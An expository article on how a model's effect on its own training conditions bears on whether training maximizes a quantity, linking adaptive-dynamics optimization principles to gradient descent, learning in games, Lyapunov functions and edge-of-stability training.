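# The dimension of environmental feedback in machine learning training

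## Background: selection, training and the environments they create

Environmental feedback, in machine learning, is the effect a model has on its own training conditions, meaning the data, rewards or opponents that determine how well it and its possible replacements do. Its dimension is how many separate numbers it takes to describe that effect. Both ideas come from evolutionary ecology, which studies evolution together with the environment in which it happens. There they help to settle the old question of whether natural selection, because it keeps what does well, must maximize something.

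Selection sometimes increases a quantity steadily. A breeder who keeps the cows that give the most milk gets, over the generations, cows that give more milk. But suppose a crowd plays rock–paper–scissors and everyone copies whoever is winning. If most people start with rock, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again. Each change is an improvement when it happens, but after three changes the crowd is back where it began, so no quantity can have increased at every step.

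Training a model also keeps what performs well, and engineers routinely describe it as maximizing a reward or minimizing a loss. Whether that description is accurate depends largely on how the model affects the conditions of its own training.

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training changes the parameters until the outputs are good, which requires a measure of how bad they currently are: the loss. The standard method, gradient descent, works out how steeply the loss L would change with each parameter and then moves all the parameters a small step downhill:

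θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full list of parameters, ∇L (the gradient) is the list of slopes, and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. Each step normally uses a random sample of the data, so the path downhill is noisy.

In supervised training, the data exist before training begins. A language model, for example, might be trained on questions with ready-made responses. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual loss, which is low when the model gives those responses a high probability. Nothing the model does during training changes the responses.

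Reinforcement learning replaces the ready-made responses with a score, called the reward. The model is treated as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. It produces outputs, each output gets a reward, and the training step makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. Outputs from the current policy are called on-policy data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of learning "inherently circular" because the method finds its own data. For large systems, *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) distinguishes the policy that generates the outputs from the policy that is learning from them, because the two inevitably diverge.

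Circular data alone are not environmental feedback. The current policy determines which outputs are scored, but it need not affect the score a given output gets. If the reward is 1 for an answer that matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, a correct answer earns 1 whichever policy produced it. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning relies on this. *REAL* (2026) notes that the derivation of the training step assumes that the reward does not explicitly depend on the policy's parameters.

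Many tasks have no answer key, so engineers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for human judgment. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes two stages. Engineers first fit the reward model to pairs of outputs in which people preferred one to the other, so that the preferred output tends to score higher. They then train the policy against those scores. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a language model's environment is the external evaluator, most often a reward model of this kind, and engineers can repeat the cycle to collect more data and improve the reward model. Repeating the cycle makes the assumption in the previous paragraph harder to maintain. If people judge the policy's latest outputs and a new reward model learns from those judgments, the policy has helped to shape its own scores in the next round.

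Some methods use a population of models. In evolution strategies, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes them, the computer makes many copies of the current model, adds small random changes to each copy's parameters, and scores every copy with the same reward function. It then uses the scores to choose the direction in which to change the original model's parameters. Other methods train several distinct models at once and have them play against each other, so each model is part of the others' environment.

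### How biologists describe selection

In biology, a type is a kind of organism with a particular set of inherited traits. The resident is the type that currently makes up the population, and a mutant is a new type that is rare at first. *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* (Gyllenberg, Metz and Service, 2011) defines the environment as anything outside an individual that influences its births, its deaths and its effect on its surroundings. An individual's environment therefore includes other members of its species, so a change in the population changes the environment of every individual in it.

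Invasion fitness is the long-run per-capita growth rate of a rare mutant in the environment that the resident population creates. Rare mutants have almost no effect on that environment, so biologists can treat it as given.

A thought experiment from Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, shows how this works, here with illustrative numbers. A wood has 100 nest sites, and only birds with a site breed. Each breeder, counted as a single bird and not a pair, raises three young, and half of all birds, old and young, survive the winter. So 100 breeders and 300 young become 200 birds in spring. A lottery gives 100 of them a site, and the rest leave. A bird in spring has a one-in-two chance of a site, and a bird with a site accounts for two birds the next spring (itself and three young, halved by winter). On average, each spring bird therefore accounts for one bird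 the next spring (1/2 × 2 = 1), so the resident type exactly replaces itself.

Suppose a mutant raises four young. With a site it accounts for 2.5 birds the next spring, and it too gets a site half the time, so its numbers grow by 25 percent a year. Once it takes over, the wood holds 250 birds each spring and the chance of a site falls to 40 percent. The four-young type then exactly replaces itself, while the three-young type would shrink by 20 percent a year. If a five-young type takes over next, spring numbers rise to 300. The four-young type, which once grew by 25 percent a year, would now shrink by a sixth each year, although only its competitors have changed.

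On the logarithmic scale usually used for growth rates, the four-young type's invasion fitness was about 0.22 among three-young residents, 0 among its own kind and −0.18 among five-young birds. Gyllenberg and colleagues prove that every resident type has zero fitness in its own environment, because a type that persists without dying out or growing without limit must have an average growth rate per head of zero. This is true however well adapted the resident is, so selection does not raise residents' own growth rates over time.

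### How the question arose

Biologists have hoped that natural selection would improve populations. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, trace this hope to Darwin, who wrote that natural selection "acts solely by and for the good of each". In 1932 Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a population climbing a fixed landscape of fitness, though he later recognized that this picture fails when a type's fitness depends on how common the various types are. In Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930, average fitness rises under selection. Since no population can keep growing faster forever, Fisher supposed that a steady deterioration of the environment cancelled the gains. He attributed this deterioration to mutation, climate and other organisms. Dieckmann and Ferrière argue that much of it comes from the evolving population itself, as when a wood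 becomes more crowded.

By the 1980s, researchers who studied life histories (when to mature, how many eggs to lay) mostly predicted evolution by maximizing either the growth rate r or the expected number of offspring in a lifetime, R0. The two quantities gave different predictions about the age and size at which animals should mature, and a heated debate followed over which was the true measure of fitness. Authors would also write that evolution maximizes R0 and that crowding keeps R0 equal to 1, which seemed contradictory. Metz and colleagues removed the confusion by insisting that fitness always depends on both the type and the environment. A resident type has an R0 of 1 in the environment it has made, but in suitable cases evolution may maximize R0 in some fixed environment, such as an empty habitat.

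Game theorists had already modelled success as depending on other players' strategies. Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, gave three conditions under which evolution leads to the life history that maximizes a fairly simple function. Which function depends on how crowding acts. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) credit them as the first, to their knowledge, to show this for r and R0. A year later, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann found the exact conditions under which any such quantity exists. They suspected that the issue had long been neglected because positive predictions win more credit than careful statements of their limits. The journal version, *When does evolution optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008), concludes that pure optimization is valid only when the feedback between population and environment is of a particularly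 simple kind.

That left a puzzle, because optimization models had a good record in the field. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain that a type no mutant can invade maximizes invasion fitness in the environment it has created. A biologist who measures the current environment and asks which trait would do best in it will therefore often get the right answer. The method fails when the environment itself has to be predicted, for example under a new fishing regime or a warmer climate.

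### From organisms to models

The correspondence with training runs like this.

| Evolutionary ecology | Training |
|---|---|
| Type | A candidate: one setting of the parameters, or one possible output |
| Resident | The current model |
| Environment | Data, reward function, opponents, and any average score that serves as a baseline |
| Rare mutant | A slightly different model, or an output that the current model seldom gives |
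| Invasion fitness | How much better the alternative does than the current model, under conditions that the current model helped to create |

For one very simple training method, the match between evolution and gradient descent is close to exact. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) applied small random mutations to all the parameters of a single network, with no population. They kept every mutation that lowered the loss, and kept those that raised it with a probability that fell as the increase grew. They proved that, as the mutations become very small, the network follows gradient descent with added noise. Their proof assumes the loss is a fixed function of the parameters, so it does not cover feedback.

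*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) gives a more general link between selection and training. It writes the change in a population's average traits as a sum of terms. The main term is the slope of performance multiplied by a matrix that describes how much the population varies in each direction. As the variants get closer to their average, the formula becomes an update to a single list of parameters, and the slope becomes the gradient. This justifies using the same vocabulary for selection and training, but it does not show that either maximizes anything, because the equation divides up any single step of change and holds equally well for steps that eventually return to their starting point.

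The correspondence is loose in several places. The largest gap is that gradient descent usually changes a single model, with no competing variants that spread or die out. Alternatives to the current model are represented only by the slope of the loss. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, still counts gradient descent as a form of selection, because in Arthur's view selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. Arthur concedes that the gradient biases the variation, which is random in the standard account, and compares gradient descent to selective breeding.

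Evolution strategies produce something like mutants, but Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that training can succeed even when every mutant is worse than the original. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 randomly altered copies at each step. Early on, a fair share of the copies beat the original. Partway through, that share fell to about zero, but the original kept improving. The random changes were large enough to do harm in nearly every direction, but some did less harm than others. Averaging the 30 changes, weighted by relative score, therefore gave a direction in which a much smaller step improved the model. Smaller random changes produced better copies but slowed training. In biology, a mutant must outgrow the resident to replace it, so "successful mutant" describes this process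 poorly.

The analogy fits better if the competing types are outputs instead of models. A policy divides a fixed total probability among its possible outputs, so one output can become more probable only if others become less so, just as one type in a full wood can spread only if others decline. Several methods also score each output relative to the average for the same question. This makes the average score zero, which roughly corresponds to the resident's zero fitness.

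Selection and training also differ in when the environment changes. Biologists commonly assume that mutations are rare enough for the environment to settle before the next one arrives. In training, the environment may change at every step or stay fixed for weeks until engineers fit a new reward model.

### No feedback, one number, several numbers

Kisdi and Geritz (2016) call the quantities through which a population affects its own growth, such as the densities of resources and predators, environmental feedback variables. If those quantities stayed fixed, individuals would not affect one another. The feedback dimension is the smallest number of such quantities that suffices for every possible mutant.

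The dimension of environmental feedback can be zero. Arthur considers a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters, where each wheel stays fixed once it shows the right letter. At one try a second, blind guessing would take about 10²⁵ years, and keeping the correct letters cuts that to roughly ten minutes. The number of correct letters never falls, and the combination does not change in response to the guesses. A fixed training set resembles the lock in this respect.

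Suppose that wheat farmers differ only in what it costs them to grow a tonne. The feedback between them then passes through one number, the price, and a higher price is good for all of them. A farmer with lower costs can expand at the current price, which drives the price down until farmers with higher costs give up. Costs fall with each replacement. *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (Diekmann, 2004) applies the same reasoning to microbes in a tank with one scarce nutrient, where the type that can live on the lowest concentration wins.

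One number is not always enough for this, because a change in that number must also help every type or harm every type. Diekmann's example is the choice of which side of the road to drive on. All that matters to a driver is the share of others who keep left, but a rise in that share helps those who keep left and endangers those who keep right. Each choice is unbeatable where it is the convention, as left is in Britain and right is in France, and neither is better.

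Feedback in rock–paper–scissors acts through two numbers, because how well rock does depends on how many people play scissors and how many play paper, and no single number can stand in for both. Side-blotched lizards in North America play a version of the game with three mating strategies. According to Dieckmann and Ferrière, males that hold territories displace males that guard mates, mate-guarders displace sneakers, and sneakers displace the territory-holders. Biologists can't predict what happens next in such a population by maximizing one quantity, so they have to work out which type can invade which.

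## How to tell whether a quantity is being maximized

A biologist who finds a population that has stopped changing can always claim that it has maximized something, by defining a function that equals 1 for the type that won and 0 for every other type. Nobody could have used this function to predict the winner, because defining it requires knowing which type won. A useful definition of maximization has to exclude such functions.

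### What counts as an optimization principle

Gyllenberg and colleagues call a function φ of an organism's type an optimization principle if maximizing φ gives the outcome of evolution under every constraint. A constraint limits which types can exist. For instance, a bird that lays more eggs may have to lay smaller ones. Biologists usually derive φ from how the population grows, then discuss how φ's maximum shifts under different trade-offs.

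The phrase "under any constraint" excludes the made-up function. If we remove the winner from the list of possible types, the new winner must have the highest φ among those that remain. The made-up function fails this test because it gives all the losers the same score. In the wood with 100 nest sites, the number of young passes this test because the type that raises the most young takes over, whichever numbers of young are possible.

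The most revealing constraint leaves only two types, X and Y. Write s_X(Y) for the invasion fitness of Y among X residents. If φ is an optimization principle, then

sign s_X(Y) = sign(φ(Y) − φ(X))

so Y spreads among X residents exactly when Y has the higher φ. In organisms that reproduce by copying themselves, a successful invader must then replace the resident. If the two settled down together, each would have to be able to invade the other, and each would need the higher φ. Every replacement therefore raises φ.

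### When one exists

Two types that exclude each other, like the two sides of the road, make such a ranking impossible, because "left" would need both a higher and a lower φ than "right". A cycle is just as fatal. Rock–paper–scissors would require

φ(rock) < φ(paper) < φ(scissors) < φ(rock)

and no number is smaller than itself.

Under mild conditions nothing else can go wrong. Gyllenberg and colleagues give the theorem, which rests on two technical assumptions. The types must form a separable metric space, which means that there is a distance between types and that some countable collection of them comes arbitrarily close to every type. (Lists of real numbers, such as a network's parameters, qualify.) Invasion fitness must also vary continuously with the mutant while the resident stays the same, and with the resident while the mutant stays the same. An optimization principle then exists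 if and only if neither of these situations ever occurs:

- Mutual exclusion: Y shrinks among X residents, and X fails to grow among Y residents.
- A weak rock–scissors–paper cycle: Y at least holds its own among X residents, Z at least holds its own among Y residents, and X grows among Z residents.

Weak cycles can include ties, so they cover a case that does not look like a cycle. Suppose X and Y can each invade the other and so coexist. Then X, X, Y is a weak cycle, because X ties with X, Y grows among X, and X grows among Y.

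If the types differ in a single trait, biologists can check all this on a chart. They put the resident's trait along the bottom and the mutant's up the side, and shade the points where the mutant grows. If there is an optimization principle, reflecting the chart in its diagonal swaps the shaded and unshaded areas. There is also no upright rectangle with two opposite corners in the unshaded area and the other two in the shaded area or on its edge, so finding one rules out every candidate for φ.

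When types vary continuously, a model passes this test only if any two types that are neutral towards each other can be invaded by exactly the same mutants when resident. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that a model chosen without special care would almost never meet this condition. Textbook models often do, which the researchers attribute to a fondness for simplifications that make the mathematics easier.

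### One number that is good for everyone

Nobody can check every pair and trio of types in a large model. Metz and colleagues found an equivalent condition that involves the environment. Write ρ(X|E) for the long-run growth rate of type X in environment E. An optimization principle exists if and only if there are two functions, φ of the type and ψ of the environment, such that

sign ρ(X|E) = sign(φ(X) + ψ(E))

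Roughly, φ measures how well a type copes and ψ measures how generous the environment is. A type grows when the sum is positive.

To prove the equivalence, let E_X be the environment that X creates as a resident. Residents have zero fitness, so φ(X) + ψ(E_X) = 0, which gives ψ(E_X) = −φ(X). A mutant Y therefore grows in that environment exactly when φ(Y) > φ(X), so φ is an optimization principle. Conversely, if φ is an optimization principle, defining ψ(E_X) as −φ(X) satisfies the sign condition. Each rise in φ lowers ψ and makes the environment less favorable, so evolution minimizes ψ, which Gyllenberg and colleagues call a pessimization principle.

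In the wood example, φ is the logarithm of the number of birds that a nest-holder accounts for the next spring, and ψ is the logarithm of the chance of getting a nest site. The fitness of the four-young type among three-young residents is ln 2.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ 0.22, as found earlier.

Metz and colleagues state the condition as a requirement that the environment affect fitness in an "effectively monotone one-dimensional manner". "One-dimensional" means that however many features the environment has, a single number ψ(E) captures everything about the environment that affects whether a type grows. "Monotone" means that raising this number never turns growth into decline for any type. "Effectively" means that these requirements apply only to whether a type grows or declines, so growth rates may depend on the environment in more complicated ways.

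A model that Gyllenberg and colleagues work through shows why that last qualification matters. Each year, a type's numbers multiply by a·f^b. The quantity f describes crowding: it is 1 in an empty habitat and falls towards 0 as the habitat fills. The number a is the type's yearly growth when there is no crowding, and b measures how badly crowding hurts it. Taking logarithms and averaging over many years gives the fitness

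ρ = ln a + bψ(E)

where ψ(E) is the long-run average of ln f. A resident's fitness is zero, so a resident brings ψ to −ln(a)/b, and evolution maximizes ln(a)/b. This holds even if the population fluctuates chaotically from year to year, because ψ is an average. Types may also differ in how much each individual adds to the crowding, but that makes no difference to the outcome. A type that does twice the damage per head just ends up half as numerous.

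One type has a = 4 and b = 2, and another has a = 6 and b = 3. In an empty habitat, the first multiplies fourfold each year and the second sixfold. But the first type outcompetes the second because its ln(a)/b is higher, at about 0.69 compared with 0.60. Once the first type's numbers have settled, it holds f at one half, since 4 × (1/2)² = 1. At that level of crowding, the second type multiplies by 6 × (1/2)³ = 0.75, so it shrinks by a quarter each year. Where the second type is resident, f settles at about 0.55, and the first type can invade, growing by about 21 percent a year.

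The second type therefore grows faster when f is above 2/3, and the first when it is below. No single score for a type could reproduce both orders, and Gyllenberg and colleagues note that the fitness in this model can't be written as a function that always rises with one such score. The sign of the fitness can be written this way, and the sign alone determines which type replaces the other.

### Why one number is not enough

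Epidemiologists long assumed that a disease evolves to maximize R0, the number of new infections one case causes in a population with no other cases. Gyllenberg and colleagues test this on several models in which healthy hosts fight, and the fights can kill infected hosts. The strains differ in how readily they infect (β) and in the rate at which infected hosts die from causes other than fighting (m).

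Suppose first that the death rate from fighting is κS, where S is the density of healthy hosts and κ is a constant for the danger of fights. One case then causes βS/(m + κS) new infections. This number rises with S for every strain, so S alone can describe the environment, and the strain that can persist on the fewest healthy hosts wins. Evolution therefore maximizes the ability to persist on few healthy hosts, not R0, the quantity epidemiologists had in mind. For example, let κ = 1 and let S = 10 in a disease-free population. A mild strain with β = 2 and m = 1 has an R0 of 1.8 and, once established, lowers S to 1. A more infectious but deadlier strain with β = 5 and m = 6 has an R0 of 3.1 but lowers S only to 1.5. The mild strain wins despite its lower R0 because it can persist at a density of healthy hosts too low for the deadlier strain.

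If healthy hosts also grow more aggressive as they become more numerous, deaths from fighting rise with the square of S, and one case causes βS/(m + κS²) new infections. The environment is still a single number, S, but a strain now fails to spread both when there are too few healthy hosts to infect and when there are so many that they kill too many of its carriers in fights. With κ = 1 again, a strain with β = 3 and m = 2 spreads only while S is between 1 and 2, and one with β = 7 and m = 12 only while S is between 3 and 4. An established strain holds S at the lower end of its own range, at 1 or 3, where the other can't spread. As with the two sides of the road, whichever is established keeps the other out, so no function φ can rank the two strains.

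In another variant, infected hosts also start fights. Their density then matters separately from S, so the environment has two dimensions, and Gyllenberg and colleagues again find no optimization principle.

### From types to training steps

Gradient training changes one model in small steps, so we examine its update field F, which gives the expected step direction at every parameter setting θ. Three tests, from strongest to weakest, can show whether following F maximizes some quantity.

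The gradient test requires F to be the gradient of some function φ of the parameters, so that F = ∇φ. Training then follows the direction in which φ increases fastest. One can check whether F is a gradient by computing its Jacobian, a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the push on parameter i changes as parameter j changes. If F is a gradient, the table is symmetric, because entries (i, j) and (j, i) are the same second derivative of φ. If the parameter space has no holes, a symmetric table also guarantees that F is a gradient.

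A fixed objective J passes automatically, since F = ∇J. It also meets the biologists' condition, because the advantage of an alternative θ′ over the current model θ is J(θ′) − J(θ), which has the form φ + ψ with φ(θ′) = J(θ′) and ψ = −J(θ). The current model affects this advantage only through J(θ), which is the same for every alternative.

The rescaling test is weaker. It requires only that

F(θ) = m(θ)∇φ(θ)

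where m(θ) is a positive number that can vary from place to place. Rescaling changes how fast training moves but not the route it takes. This is the local form of the evolutionary criterion. The biological papers do not make that connection to training, so the following derivation is an extension of their result made here.

Let s_θ(θ′) be the advantage of an alternative θ′ under the conditions that the current model θ creates, and suppose that the training step points in the direction in which this advantage grows fastest. For a small change δ in the parameters, the advantage is approximately F(θ)·δ. If an optimization principle φ exists and is smooth, the corresponding change in φ is approximately ∇φ(θ)·δ. The sign condition requires the two to have the same sign for every small δ. If the arrows F and ∇φ pointed in different directions, some δ would be uphill for one and downhill for the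 other. They must therefore point in the same direction, and F is a positive multiple of ∇φ. (This assumes that φ is level only where training rests.)

The crowding model shows the difference between the two tests. If a and b could change by small steps, selection would push them in the direction

F = (1/a, −ln(a)/b)

The push on b depends on a, but the push on a does not depend on b, so the Jacobian is not symmetric and F fails the gradient test. However, dividing F by b gives the gradient of ln(a)/b, so F passes the rescaling test with m = b.

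The same approach locates the source of any asymmetry. Suppose that a candidate θ′ scores f(θ′, E(θ)) in the environment created by the current model θ, and that the update is myopic, meaning that it improves the score as if the environment were fixed. The Jacobian of F is then the sum of two parts. The first comes from varying the candidate in a fixed environment, and it is always symmetric because it is a matrix of second derivatives. The second comes from environmental feedback, the way the environment shifts as θ changes, so any asymmetry must come from this part. If the feedback only adds the same amount to every candidate's score, the second part vanishes and F remains a gradient.

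An update that accounted for its effect on the environment would follow the gradient of f(θ, E(θ)) and pass the gradient test. In evolution, this function would be useless because every resident has the same fitness in its own environment.

Refuting the rescaling test takes a closed loop. If one can travel through the parameter space and return to the start with F pushing forwards all the way, φ would have to rise throughout the trip and still end where it began. This is rock–paper–scissors in small steps. With three or more parameters there is also a local check, a standard result in calculus. For any three parameters i, j and k, F must satisfy

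F_i(∂_jF_k − ∂_kF_j) + F_j(∂_kF_i − ∂_iF_k) + F_k(∂_iF_j − ∂_jF_i) = 0

where ∂_j means the rate of change as parameter j varies. With only two parameters this check has nothing to test, and only loops can refute.

F compares the current model only with its neighbours, so passing the test does not imply that a full evolutionary ranking exists. For example, a smooth field in a single parameter is always a gradient, so it passes even if distant candidates exclude each other as the two disease strains do. The comparison with neighbours is the relevant one for gradient training, but not for a method that can jump to a very different model.

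The Lyapunov test is the weakest of the three. It requires a function V that rises (or, for a loss, falls) along every path until training comes to rest. F can point in any direction less than 90 degrees from the steepest ascent of V. An optimization principle should still hold under constraints, but V may not. Suppose that V = x + y and that F pushes x up at rate 2 and y down at rate 1. Training raises V, but if an engineer freezes x and trains only y, V falls. If a field passes the rescaling test, freezing some parameters still leaves the others moving uphill on φ.

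### Games between learners

When several models train against or alongside one another, each is part of the others' environment. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) analyses the case in which each model descends the gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters. Together these gradients form a vector field ξ, and training moves the whole system along −ξ. In general, ξ is not the gradient of any single function.

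Their main tool, which Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) had introduced in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, is a way to split the Jacobian J of ξ. Any square table is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

S = ½(J + Jᵀ), A = ½(J − Jᵀ)

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game: ξ passes the gradient test, and all the players together descend one function, the potential, even if none of them has it as its own loss. If S is zero everywhere, it is a Hamiltonian game, named after the equations that describe frictionless motion in physics. Letcher and colleagues prove that in such a game half the squared length of ξ stays constant during training, provided that the steps are very small. The players then circle the equilibrium without approaching it, as in the bilinear game that serves as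 the simplest model of adversarial training. Most games combine the two kinds of motion.

Players with opposed interests can play a potential game rather than a Hamiltonian one. Letcher and colleagues give an example in which one player minimizes x² + y² by choosing x and the other minimizes −(x² + y²) by choosing y. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, yet together they descend the single function x² − y². Neither player's choice affects the other's gradient, so there is no feedback between them that affects training. Letcher and colleagues also note that any game becomes zero-sum if one includes an extra player whose loss is minus the sum of the others' losses, so knowing that a game is zero-sum tells us little about how training will behave.

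Nor does a nonzero antisymmetric part prove that nothing is being minimized. Take a game with the losses x²/2 + 3xy for the player who controls x and y²/2 + xy for the player who controls y. Its Jacobian has the rows (1, 3) and (1, 1), which is not symmetric. But if we multiply the second player's loss by three, both players' gradients fit the single function

φ = x²/2 + 3xy + 3y²/2

In the original game, φ still falls at every moment because each player moves downhill on it, though at different rates. Game theorists call this a weighted potential game. The rescaling test does not allow a separate scale for each player, but φ remains a good guide even if one player stops learning.

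Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) point out in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that training cannot enter a periodic orbit when it follows the gradient of a single function, but gradient learning in games can. They also construct games in which training converges to a point where at least one player could still lower its own cost by moving alone, so convergence does not guarantee that every player has reached an optimum.

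### Why a Lyapunov function alone is weak evidence

*Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, by Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), shows how little the Lyapunov test demands. They consider any learning rule that lowers some loss L and prove that, if the steps are small enough, its update g has the form

g = −M⁻¹∇L

where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix, which amounts to a way of stretching distances in parameter space. In the stretched space, the update is the steepest way down. This sounds like a strong result, but M can differ at every point, and Shoji and colleagues build it from the update itself. They also work out how much stretching it takes. If the update follows the gradient exactly, no direction needs more stretching than any other. At 60 degrees from the gradient, the largest stretch must be at least 3.7 times the smallest, and at 80 degrees about 11 times. A large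 ratio is a sign that the loss describes only a small part of what the update does.

The result also covers rules that increase the loss for a while, provided it falls over a longer period, and losses that change with time. Training can therefore be written as descent in this sense even when it has no fixed objective.

In 1978 the mathematician Charles Conley published an even more general result, which Norton (1995) proposes to call *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems*. A point is chain recurrent if one can leave it, follow the motion, and get back with the help of nudges, however small the permitted nudges are. Every point on a cycle is chain recurrent. Conley proved that for any continuous motion in a closed, bounded region, there is a function that falls steadily along the motion except at the chain recurrent points, and stays constant on each connected group of them. *α-Rank*,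 a 2019 paper on ranking AI systems that play games, concludes that every game is a "potential" game if cycles count as end points.

A function of this kind always exists, but it may be useless. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Under the standard evolutionary model of learning, the players' strategies cycle, and *α-Rank* notes that every state is chain recurrent and linked to every other. Conley's function therefore has the same value at every state.

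The function can be constant even if every path comes to rest. In Norton's example, a point moves anticlockwise round a circle and stops if it reaches the top or bottom. A point that starts on the right ends at the top, and one that starts on the left ends at the bottom. A function that rose along every path would have to be higher at the top than at the bottom, and also higher at the bottom than at the top. Training that reliably stops may therefore have no Lyapunov function in the strict sense.

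*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) gives an example of the opposite case, a genuine Lyapunov function that carries no information. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. The paper describes a learning rule that picks one equilibrium and moves the players straight towards it. The distance to that equilibrium falls at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function. But one has to know the equilibrium to write the function down, just as one has to know the winning type to write down the function that equals 1 for the winner. The paper proves that computing even one step of this rule is as hard as finding an equilibrium.

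If a learning rule's steps are easy to compute and some Lyapunov function tracks its progress towards equilibrium in every game, no such function can be easy to compute unless two classes of computational problem, PPAD and CLS, are the same. So an engineer who wants to know what a training method maximizes needs a Lyapunov function they can write down and evaluate before knowing where training will end, not just a proof that one exists.

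## Supervised learning with a fixed loss

Language models first learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large collection of existing text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is high when the token that actually comes next had a low probability:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(token n | the tokens before it)

The sum runs over all N tokens in the collection. The "tokens before it" also come from the collection rather than the model, so a bad prediction at one position doesn't change the text at the next. If the collection stays the same throughout training, the dimension of environmental feedback is zero.

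### A line through four points

A model with two parameters shows what follows. It predicts y as a + bx, and its training data are the four points (−3, 2), (−1, 2), (1, 4) and (3, 8). With half the average squared error as the loss, the algebra gives

L(a, b) = ½ + ½(a − 4)² + (5/2)(b − 1)²

The best line is 4 + x, with a loss of ½. A flat line at 0 has a loss of 11 and a flat line at 4 has a loss of 3, so the second is better by 8, whichever line is the current model. The difference in loss between any two language models on a fixed collection of text also doesn't depend on which model is current, so minus the loss is an optimization principle.

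Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Along it, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖²

which is negative until the gradient reaches zero. In the regression, that happens only at the best line. A neural network can also come to rest at points that are not the minimum, but the loss will have fallen all the way there.

### Steps that are too large

In practice, gradient descent takes steps of finite size, η. In the regression, each step multiplies the error in a by 1 − η and the error in b by 1 − 5η. With η = 0.1, the error in b halves at each step. With η = 0.5, it is multiplied by −1.5, so b overshoots further each time. Starting from the flat line at 0, the loss then goes from 11 to 8.1 to 13.7 and keeps growing. The error in b grows when the curvature of the loss in that direction, here 5, exceeds 2/η.

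In a neural network, the curvature of the loss changes during training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) measured the sharpness, the curvature in the most curved direction, in networks trained on the full dataset at every step. Sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods.

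Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why such training doesn't diverge. In one of their runs, an image classifier trained with η = 0.01 reached the sharpness threshold of 2/η = 200 at around step 2,900 and began to bounce between the walls of a valley in the loss. When the parameters are a distance x from the valley floor, the gradient gains an extra term, ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness. Bouncing therefore pushes the parameters towards wider parts of the valley, where sharpness is lower. Once sharpness drops below 2/η, the bouncing dies down, and the cycle can start again.

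Averaging out the bounces leaves a smooth path, which Cohen and colleagues call the central flow. It matches gradient flow while sharpness stays below 2/η. At the threshold, it leaves out the part of each step that would raise sharpness further. They prove that the loss never rises along this path, so it serves as a Lyapunov function for training. It is a useful one because an engineer can approximate it during training by computing the loss at a running average of the parameters. However, the derivation of the flow is informal. The flow predicted real training runs closely, but less well at very large step sizes, and it covers only training on the full dataset.

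In *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) found another quantity that falls steadily: the sharpness that training would end with if it switched to infinitely small steps at the current point. They proved this for very simple networks and observed it in practical ones. This quantity is harder to use because evaluating it means finishing the training run by another method.

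The bouncing itself resembles a game. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, describe two successive settings of the parameters by their midpoint w and half the gap between them, δ. Both then follow the gradient of one function,

Ψ(w, δ) = ½[L(w + δ) + L(w − δ)] − ‖δ‖²/η

but the midpoint moves down it and the gap moves up. A fixed loss can thus produce the motion of two opposed players when there is only one model and the data never change.

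Language models often train near this edge as well. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further training at various step sizes. The simulation was often stable at or just below the real step size and diverged just above it. This effect could disappear after a large cut in step size, and it was absent for most of training when batches were small. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied both the step size and the batch size in their simulations, using a 150-million-parameter model. They concluded that most training is at an edge whatever the batch size, but that the instability comes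 from noise when batches are small or medium. No one has shown that the central-flow result extends to this noisy case.

### Adam and weight decay

Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients move further than they otherwise would. If we hold the divisors constant and keep the steps small, every parameter still moves downhill and the loss still falls. But the steps no longer follow the steepest direction, which affects the tests in the previous section.

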